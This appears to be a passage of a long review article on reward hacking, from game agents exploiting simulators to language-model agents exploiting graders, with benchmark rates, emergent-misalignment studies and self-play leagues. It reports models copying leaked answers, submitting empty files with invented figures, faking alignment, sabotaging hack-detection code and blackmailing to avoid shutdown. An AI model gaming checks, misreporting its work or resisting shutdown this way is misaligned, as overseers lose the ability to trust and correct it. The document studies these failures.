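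In another experiment, the researchers rewarded only the final result, which ruled out this trick, but the agents found a different exploit. They learned to run out of the area where the training program controlled them, and StarCraft II's built-in computer player then took over and fought well. The rewards rose, and the researchers believed training was succeeding until they watched the battles. They then changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer step in.

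### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions, such as a proxy and the true reward. The pair is hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

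J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from one policy to the other can raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner values these outcomes at 1 and 2. The proxy reverses the owner's ranking, so the pair of proxy and true rewards is hackable. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, it doesn't reverse the owner's ranking of any two sets of rooms, so the pair is unhackable.

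This changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, is worth 0.5 under both the proxy reward and the owner's reward. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's reward, so the worse policy now scores higher under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. If the set includes all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one gives all policies the same return. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Small changes to a random policy can shift these frequencies in any direction, so unless the two returns always rise and fall together or one is constant, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

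Potential-based shaping passes this strict test because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but OpenAI Five's plain bonuses fail it, even with the opponents held fixed. OpenAI Five still became an excellent player, which illustrates Skalse and colleagues' caveat that a hackable reward does not guarantee that training will find a policy that hacks it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the test too restrictive. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require a reasonable proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. They define hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy earned. By this standard OpenAI Five did not hack its reward, because training on that reward made the agent much better at winning.

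Skalse's definition of reward hacking directly covers only one of the four kinds of exploit, flaws in the reward. It treats the environment as given, so a simulator error counts only if the true reward gives less credit for using it than the proxy reward does. An unexpected strategy that achieves what the designers want raises both rewards and is not hacking. Beating a weak opponent is not hacking either if winning is both the proxy and the true reward. The agent may lose to other opponents, but changing the opponent changes the environment, and the definition compares the two rewards within a single environment.

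Terminology still varies. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits that target the reward or its measurement, and uses "specification gaming" for the wider problem of satisfying a goal as literally stated without achieving its purpose.

### Box surfing and other exploits

Riding on boxes, which OpenAI called box surfing, depended on how the simulator moved agents. An agent moved by applying a force to itself, whether or not it was touching the ground, and it could attach itself to an object by grabbing it. A seeker standing on a box could therefore grab the box, push itself sideways, and take the box along. A person cannot move a crate this way while standing on it, because they have nothing outside the crate to push against.

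Seekers in the hide-and-seek game learned to reach the hiders' shelter by riding on boxes. The boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, and the hiders had locked the ramps at the edge of the playing area, but a locked ramp can still be climbed. A seeker dragged a box to a ramp, climbed up, stepped onto the box, and rode it to the shelter. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, this strategy surprised the researchers, although the first four stages had not. "We were not expecting that to happen," researcher Bowen Baker said, "but it was exciting when it did."

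In its post on the project, OpenAI warns that agents often exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways. The technology site Packt Hub lists the post's examples, which include box surfing and three others.

| Exploit | Advantage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run away endlessly behind a box | Seekers never see them | Designers added walls and a penalty for leaving |
| Hiders push ramps out through the wall | Seekers have nothing to climb | A simpler version penalised agents for taking objects outside |
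| Seekers run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle | They launch themselves upwards | No specific fix reported |
| Seekers surf on boxes | They get into shelters | Hiders learned to lock the boxes |

The hiders learned to run endlessly in early versions, where the ground had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won this way, whereas Packt Hub says they learned it only in rare cases. Both may be right if the strategy was hard to discover but unbeatable once learned.

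Baker and colleagues penalised agents 10 points for going outside an 18-metre square. A hider can earn at most 144 points in a game, 1 for each step after the seekers start moving. The penalty presumably applied at every step outside, turning a reward of 1 into −9, because a single deduction would still leave a hider with as much as 134.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes the endless running as reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues class it as an environment exploit, although they say it could fit either category because the designers changed both the reward and the playing area.

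The published accounts describe the fixes in more detail than how the team noticed each exploit. The reward would not have reliably revealed the exploits, since a hider that has run off behind a box scores the same as one in a good shelter. Even the statistics on object movement rose only slightly when box surfing began, so somebody had to watch the agents play, as in the StarCraft battles.

### Whether box surfing was a failure

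Box surfing succeeded under the rules OpenAI had programmed, because it let the seekers see more hiders. It also led to another stage of competition, which was what the researchers were studying.

But Baker and colleagues also wanted skills grounded in realistic physics. They list box surfing among "unwanted behaviors" and call for ways to create environments without them. A robot that learned to travel by box surfing could not use that skill outside the simulator.

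How much an exploit matters depends on what the simulator is for. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the shooting game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game. It found ways of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, but these do not work in the real game. Its designers wanted a policy for the real game, so the exploit defeated their purpose. Nobody planned to use the hide-and-seek agents outside their simulator, so box surfing did little harm.

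### When competition corrects an exploit

The hiders learned to lock the boxes without help from the designers. Quanta dates this to about 458 million games, roughly 70 million games after box surfing appeared. This is the best evidence in hide-and-seek that competition can correct exploits. The correction was limited because the simulator still let seekers surf on any box the hiders had no time to lock.

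Competition can correct an exploit only if the exploit harms an agent that is still learning and can discover a counter-strategy. The hiders' endless running harmed the seekers, who had no counter because the hiders had a head start and could keep it on unlimited ground. The seekers also couldn't reach ramps that had been pushed outside the walls.

Removing every ramp would also have prevented box surfing, because seekers needed a ramp to get onto a box. The hiders could have used one simulator error to counter another. Competition rewards any strategy that wins, so agents have no reason to return to realistic play.

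If an exploit benefits both sides, neither has a reason to stop it. This cannot happen when one side's gain is always the other's loss, but it can with shaped rewards. Suppose a bug gives a team a reward of 5 for standing in a certain place all game, while a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If both teams stand there, they draw and earn 5 each, whereas a team that leaves to win earns only 1.

Subtracting the opponents' reward, as OpenAI did in Dota 2, removes the shared gain but not the exploit. If both teams stand still to use the bug, each gets 5 − 5 = 0. If one leaves and wins, it gets 1 for the win, while its opponents get 5 from the bug minus 1 for the loss, or 4. After subtraction, the winning team has 1 − 4 = −3, so each team has to keep using the bug as long as the other does.

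Competition also failed in an experiment with PAIRED, a method in which one agent designs tasks for two others, an antagonist and a protagonist. The designer and the antagonist receive more reward when the antagonist outperforms the protagonist. This should produce tasks that are difficult for the protagonist but possible to solve. In a robotics experiment described by Dharna and colleagues, the designer could change the resistance of a robot's joints while it moved. The designer appeared to recognise which agent it was facing, and made the task easier for the antagonist and much harder for the protagonist. The protagonist had an incentive to improve but could not overcome the resistance, and training failed. The researchers did not establish how the designer told the two agents apart.

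### More capable agents and flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues tested whether stronger agents understand a task better or are better at finding flaws in the reward. They used four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained agents on each, and measured the true reward separately. Their main experiment varied the number of parameters in the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

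| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell in larger networks | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | No |
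| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. Agents with smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which raised the average speed but left the car's passengers stuck.

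Suppose 20 cars each travel at 20 metres per second if the car merges. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 22, and the average speed rises to 20.9. The average time to cover one kilometre is 50 seconds if the car merges, but about 75 seconds if it stops for ten minutes before driving on.

Such proxies can look reasonable beforehand. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, even for trained agents that were hacking the reward. Gradual trends in smaller networks also gave little warning of the abrupt changes. The researchers tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller network, but each detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, compared with 50% for guessing.

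Capability was measured by training time as well as network size. In Riverraid, a proxy reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but training longer on it eventually lowered the true reward. Some agents also found a simulator bug that held their plane still at the start of the level, which let them survive without shooting.

The diabetes case is more debatable. The larger networks reduced patients' health risk, which the proxy rewarded, but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. This is a failure only for a patient who cares more about cost than about risk. The researchers also chose all nine flaws themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail.

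These 2022 results come from single-task networks, some of them tiny. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the traffic, COVID-19 and diabetes settings to test a remedy. They penalised agents for departing from a base policy both in the situations they visited and in how they acted there. This raised the true reward above the base policy's in every setting and worked better than the usual penalty on actions alone. The penalty can be weaker when the proxy tracks the true reward more closely.

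Later studies of language models found different relationships between capability and reward hacking. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger models hacked less on long coding tasks, although even the strongest did so to some extent. Nearly all the models passed the tests they could see, but weaker ones did much worse on hidden tests. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), hacking appeared only above a certain model size. These findings are compatible because a model needs some ability to find a flaw in its grader, but a more capable model can more often earn the reward by doing the task properly.

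## Reward hacking by language-model agents

A language-model agent can find a flaw in its grader by opening a folder, whereas the seekers in hide-and-seek needed hundreds of millions of games to discover box surfing. In one task from the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, an agent has to search a large log for records that match certain conditions, which takes about eight tool calls when done as intended. OpenAI's o3 looked around first, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two calls.

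In another task, the agent has to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek's R1-Zero read the checking program, found that it never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented figures. In its written reasoning, R1-Zero described this as a practical way to submit something valid in the time available.

In the benchmark, 31% of the exploits involved faking or skipping required steps, and another 24% involved using leaked information. Agents also altered the code that measured their performance, wrote programs that handled only the visible test cases, and exploited loose rules for reading their output.

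A model without tools can also hack its reward, usually by writing what its grader favors. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list padded answers, flattery and fabricated reasoning as examples. They attribute these to graders that compress many qualities into a single score, so a valid proof and a made-up one can earn the same reward.

### Measured rates

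The benchmark tests 13 models on four kinds of work: processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reassembling scattered records. Each agent gets a command line, a Python interpreter and a folder of files, and its instructions do not mention monitoring or cheating. The grader checks the result against hidden data, and a separate program searches the logs for exploits. A run can therefore be both correct and exploitative, as happened when o3 copied answers.

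Every task has a standard version and a harder one, with more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks. Both offer the same opportunities to cheat. These are the results for nine of the models:

| Model | Correct results | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
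| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek built V3 and R1-Zero on the same pretrained model, then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero hacked at a much higher rate than V3 in all four kinds of work, which is the benchmark's best evidence that reinforcement learning encourages hacking. But R1-Zero also lacked V3's ordinary training in how to behave, which could account for part of the difference. The two Claude 4.5 models had reinforcement learning as one part of a broader training process, and the benchmark detected no cheating by either on the standard tasks.

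All 13 models cheated more on the harder tasks, which took a median of 23 tool calls to complete honestly, compared with 12 for the standard tasks. For the Claude 4.5 models, the increase is too small to be reliable on its own. Cheating also rose sharply when agents had to complete a chain of five or more linked steps. The fifth step is the first whose result the agent cannot check, because the grader uses data the agent never sees.

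Securing the environment cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left the share of correct results almost unchanged, at 82.8% instead of 83.2%. The simple changes kept the grader's files out of reach, verified each step, rejected malformed output and randomised intermediate results. However, all 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may find exploits that the benchmark's logging rules do not detect. Monitoring the models' reasoning would help only partly, because 28% of exploits came without an explicit justification even where the reasoning was readable.

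### The safety gridworlds in text

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based tests from 2017, into text. Some of these tests give the agent an observed reward and also keep a hidden score for what the designers want, which let the researchers measure the gap between the two directly. The prompts showed the models the grid and the available moves but not the goal.

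Boat Race recreates the problem of the boat in the lagoon. The agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. In one episode, GPT-5-mini began stepping on and off a single arrow tile, and continued even after its reasoning included a remark that it had been going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps instead, and its average hidden score was 48.4, compared with 12.7 for GPT-5-mini.

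In another test, a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present, and the designers want the agent to avoid it either way. All four models took the shortcut regardless. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4.

Some of these failures occurred because the models were never told the intended goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Good scores could also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on a test of whether agents resist being switched off, but only because it mistook the off-switch for an object to collect and walked into it.

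To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, the researchers trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both the observed reward and the hidden score. In Boat Race, all four learned the back-and-forth loop, and the two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 with a hidden score near zero. In the supervisor test, training raised both scores for the 14B model, but the observed reward reached about 40 and the hidden score only about 25.

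In Boat Race, the trained models gained nothing by abandoning the designers' goal, because the laps that Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed earned an observed reward of 24, about as much as the loop. The trained models found the loop first and never tried a full lap, so training had no laps to reinforce. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence, which leads them to head straight for the nearest reward and stop exploring. Finer credit assignment, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer record of past moves did not help. A bonus for varied output either changed nothing or made the text incoherent.

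In other cases, the reward rises during training while performance on the task falls. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3B model on mathematics problems with a loophole planted in the prompt. The training reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at about 0.5, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

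As a remedy, the researchers first train the model briefly on clean examples and record the main directions in which its parameters move. They then allow reinforcement learning to change the parameters only along those directions. This kept the true reward between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. The method requires trustworthy examples, and the researchers tested it on only one small model.

### From hacking to other misbehaviour

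No game project reported an agent that learned an exploit and then misbehaved in unrelated ways. The game agents had few other behaviours to change and could not recognise an exploit as cheating. Language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of text about cheating and the kind of person who cheats.

In the mildest form of spread, learning one hack can make a model more likely to use others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of these exploits, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used exploits they had not been trained on more often, whether or not they were asked to hack, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

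In November 2025, Anthropic reported a much wider spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a pretrained model about several ways to fool a test suite, either by training it on synthetic documents that described the hacks or by describing them in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks where the hacks worked.

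At about the point when the model learned to reward hack, its behaviour also worsened in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' values. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained such deceptive reasoning. When they asked for help with a program to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Training had rewarded none of this behaviour. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

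Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three measures worked better: stopping the model from hacking at all, making the safety training more varied, and saying in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable. With the third, the model still hacked almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

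### Why permission limits the spread

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes a set of such prompts. The most permissive is a request to hack whenever possible, because this will help the developers understand their environments. A milder one sets passing the grading script as the only goal. Others forbid hacking, and the harshest includes the claim that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do it. The permissive versions are called inoculation prompts.

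The usual explanation is that permission changes what a hack implies about the model. Suppose a pretrained model can play two characters, one helpful and one malicious, and starts with a 5% chance of playing the malicious one. The other numbers are also invented:

| | Hacking forbidden | Hacking permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the helpful character hacks | 1% | 90% |
| Chance that the malicious character hacks | 50% | 90% |
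| Chance that a hack came from the malicious character | 72% | 5% |

The 72% comes from Bayes' rule: (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01). Training strengthens whatever in the network made the rewarded action likely, although it does not calculate such probabilities. Rewarding a hack therefore mostly strengthens the malicious character when hacking is forbidden. When hacking is permitted, both characters hack equally often, so the reward does not favour either one.

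A second explanation is that the model ties the behaviour to the prompt. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation as moving the triggers for harmful behaviour outside the situations a model normally encounters. An experiment in *Countdown-Code* (2026) fits this account. Two Qwen models hacked nearly 100% of the time when the prompt included an extra sentence hinting that the test would pass, and almost never after the researchers removed that sentence.

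If the second explanation is right, a prompt similar to the one used in training may still trigger the misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found this in models fine-tuned on examples of bad behaviour with an inoculation prompt. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. Fine-tuning on the model's own text, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced the effect but didn't remove it. These experiments used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so the problem may be smaller in training like Anthropic's.

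Diluting bad examples with good ones had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of harmless conversations and code with hidden security flaws. Even when 90% of the mixture was flawed code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when the prompt asked for answers in a code format.

### Replications and failures to replicate

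In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, to reproduce both the spread from reward hacking to other misbehaviour and the benefit of giving the model permission to hack. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and described two ways of cheating in the prompt. They averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. The five runs without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With permission, the average was close to that of models that never learned to hack.

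The researchers also tried giving the model permission to hack before reinforcement learning. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described hacking favorably, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to hack, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55.

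Documents could create a new association, though. When Jose and Stastny used documents that linked hacking to judging actions by their consequences, the model judged actions that way more often after it learned to hack. They suggest that documents on this scale can add a link but cannot override one from pretraining, such as the link between hacking and bad character. This would also explain why the model's stated opinion of hacking did not predict its behavior after training. The evidence comes from one model and one set of tasks.

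Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got weaker results at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, which learned to hack in most runs, but how far misalignment spread beyond hacking varied greatly from test to test. The 7B Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in another, yet gave misaligned answers to general questions only 2.5–3.5% of the time. Inoculation prompts, which tell the model that hacking is allowed, brought no clear benefit. Runs with these prompts had the highest rates of framing and of disrupting a monitor, though the comparison used only one run per prompt.

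It also used a KL penalty, which Golechha and colleagues found can change what a model writes. In runs with the penalty, models often wrote as if they were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. This may be because the penalty discourages unusual text, and reasoning about cheating is unusual. These runs also showed less spread.

At the other extreme, researchers who trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning alone found essentially no spread from reward hacking to wider misbehaviour. They used a wide variety of coding tasks and let the models discover the hacks themselves. Both models came to hack frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, but they scored about zero on Anthropic's tests of wider misbehaviour. Even prompts that called hacking evil did not change this.

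Hacking alone is therefore not enough to cause the spread, and nobody has established what else is needed. Golechha and colleagues suggest that models with a weaker sense of identity may be less likely to conclude that they are bad, and that a few memorable tricks may teach a model less about itself than a broad habit of cheating. The GPT-OSS and Kimi result counts against the second idea, because those models learned many different hacks. Another possibility is that describing the hacks beforehand, as all the successful experiments did, leads the model to see them as a single kind of wrongdoing.

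### Alignment training that carries over

Good behaviour can also generalise. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar scenarios in which it behaved well.

Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and that the rate fell to 3% when the same responses included the ethical reasoning behind them. The researchers then tried examples in which the user, rather than the model, faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of these worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test.

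Training on the scenarios improved scores on that test but not on separate audits, whereas the advice improved both. In another experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Jose and Stastny's documents had no such benefit, perhaps because they required the model to approve of something it already associated with bad behaviour. The Anthropic experiments used older models and fictional dilemmas, and did not test whether this training would prevent the spread in a model that later learns to hack.

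### The argument from game exploits to misalignment

The game exploits are often cited as early warnings about language models. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The reward is a proxy for what developers want.
2. Training finds behaviour that raises the reward without serving its purpose.
3. The model learns something more general than the particular exploit.
4. What it learns leads to harm in situations that training did not cover.
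5. Developers fail to notice or correct this in time.

The games and the measured rates of hacking both support the first two premises. The games provide almost no evidence on the other three, so it has to come from language models. That evidence is mixed on whether hacking teaches a model anything general, since hacking generalized strongly in Anthropic's experiment but not in others. The evidence on detection is more worrying, because a model can pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. As for harm, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have been looking mainly for information about their scoring.

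The model might acquire a bad character and misbehave even when there is nothing to gain, or it might learn to seek whatever its grader rewards. In the second case, it would behave well whenever it expected good behaviour to score highly, so it could pass any test it recognised as a test. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a model that learns to treat the grader as separate from the task has learned a strategy it can use anywhere.

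### Whether trained agents seek reward

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training an agent on reward need not make the agent want reward. In the policy gradient, the return only determines how strongly training reinforces the actions that came before it. The formula does not require the policy to represent the reward, let alone pursue it. The agent ends up with whatever habits and aims happened to precede reward, and these may have nothing to do with the reward signal.

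The games fit this view well. The boat that circled the lagoon may not have had any notion of points. It had learned to make certain turns in response to certain images, and would presumably have kept circling for a while if the scoring had stopped. In another experiment, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

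Language models differ because they have read about graders and rewards and can reason about them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether such beliefs affect what a model does. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained them on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one set, graders reward a certain coding style f and the developer prefers the alternative. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The grader gap is

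rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the developer prefers f

If a model uses the style 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that always followed the developer's wishes and zero for one that ignored both.

The researchers applied this to saved copies (checkpoints) of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning. The gap grew during training, while the models' preferences between other authorities, such as users and the developer, changed little. In one test of honesty, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint's belief about which choice the grader rewarded strongly affected whether it kept the promise, but an early checkpoint's belief had little effect.

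They also tested a version of GPT-OSS-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. This supports the method, since one would expect a model trained to hack to give more weight to the grader.

These results answer part of Turner's objection. They show that reinforcement learning can produce a model whose behaviour depends on what it believes the grader wants. They do not show that it usually does, or that the model values reward for its own sake. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* argues that such training might have led them to favour the developer. It also points out that it is odd for a model to believe that a company has a strong policy on for-loops.

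Other evidence comes from what models write. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks reasoning about grading or oversight that the scenario itself does not mention. It became more common during o3's reinforcement learning, even in tests where the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Later alignment training had very different effects on different tests:

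| Test | Reasoning about oversight, before → after | Misbehaviour, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately doing badly on a quiz | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

OpenAI could not tell whether the improvement in the first test meant that the model had become more honest or that it had stopped writing such thoughts down. It found no sign of a malicious character in the checkpoints it examined, and successful hacking was rare in that stretch of training. The o3 results therefore better fit the version of the argument in which a model attends to its grader than the one in which it turns bad.

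This kind of reasoning seems rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled staff conversations with the coding tool Codex and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. It is more common in training. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

### Models that reason about their own training

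A model that understands how training works could also consider how its actions will affect later versions of itself. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* cites evidence that models sometimes choose their behaviour with later checkpoints in mind, and in some cases describe those checkpoints as future versions of themselves.

None of the game agents could have reasoned this way. OpenAI Five changed with every update, but it had no information about the updates and no way to steer them.

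Such reasoning would make a model's motives harder to identify. Suppose a model has an aim that its developers would remove if they saw it. The model can best protect that aim by giving the answers the grader rewards, since training changes a model least when its behaviour already scores well. Højmark and colleagues' test would show a large grader gap for both this model and one that simply aims to score well, and the researchers count both as reward-seeking.

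## Agents trained to find weaknesses

An agent that trains only against itself can keep changing without improving. Suppose a policy for rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. Training against it produces a policy that always plays paper, the next one always plays scissors, and the one after that always plays rock again, even though each policy beats the one before it.

Fictitious self-play avoids this by training each new version against all the earlier ones equally. If the first version plays rock, the second plays paper. Paper is also the best reply to those two together, averaging 0.5 if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. After one rock and three papers, scissors averages 0.5 and paper only 0.25, so the next version plays scissors. Over time, the mixture of all versions approaches one third of each move, which no opponent can beat on average. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture converges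 to a Nash equilibrium, but the latest version on its own may still be easy to beat.

### OpenAI Five's past opponents

OpenAI Five played 20% of its training games against past versions of itself to prevent what Berner and colleagues call "strategy collapse". An agent that only has to beat its immediate predecessor can win with a narrow set of strategies, and it forgets how to handle others.

Each past version i had a quality score qᵢ, and training picked it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. Every ten iterations, a copy of the current agent joined the pool with the highest existing score. If the current agent beat version i, that version's score changed to

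qᵢ − 0.01 / (N · pᵢ)

where N is the number of past versions. If the past version won, its score stayed the same.

In a pool of 100, an old version of the agent with a 1% chance of selection loses 0.01 from its score after a defeat, which cuts its weight by about 1%. A version with a 0.1% chance loses 0.1, which cuts its weight by about 10%. The larger cut makes up for playing less often, so the rate at which a version's score falls depends on the share of its games it loses, not on how often it plays. When the agent was improving quickly, old versions soon dropped out. Later in training, when progress was slower, the agent faced a much wider range of old versions.

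### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind went further. Nine of the twelve agents training in AlphaStar's league were exploiters, whose job was to find weaknesses in the others.

| Agent | Number | Trains against | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35%), all past players (50%), past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat (15%) | At regular intervals | Never |
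| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their past versions if it rarely wins | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | Every time |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | When it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | 25% of the time |

Suppose a main agent neglects its defence against flying units. A main exploiter learns to attack with them, and a frozen copy of it joins the league. The main agents then play that copy until they can beat it. Meanwhile, the exploiter returns to the policy learned from human games and looks for another weakness. It can specialise in one trick, even if a prepared opponent would beat it easily. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat.

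The main agents can only learn from an exploiter if they meet it often enough. Vinyals and colleagues therefore chose past opponents by how hard they were to beat. If x is the agent's probability of beating an opponent, that opponent's weight is

(1 − x)^p

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. An agent with three possible opponents would choose them as follows:

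| Chance of beating the opponent | Equal selection | p = 1 | p = 2 | Weight x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

With p = 2, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the hardest opponent gets 0.64 / 0.90 = 71% of the games. An opponent the agent always beats gets none. The last column shows an alternative weighting that favours evenly matched opponents. The league used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling.

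Training against every opponent equally often can leave a serious weakness in place. Suppose an agent wins 90% of games against 99 opponents and always loses to the hundredth, for an average of 89.1%. Learning to beat the hundredth opponent 80% of the time might lower its win rate against the others to 85%. Its average would then fall to 84.95%, so an agent maximising its average would keep the weakness.

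Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3 million cycles in the finished league that included at least one exploiter. A cycle was a set of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents, whose newer versions consistently beat older ones.

### What the exploiters added

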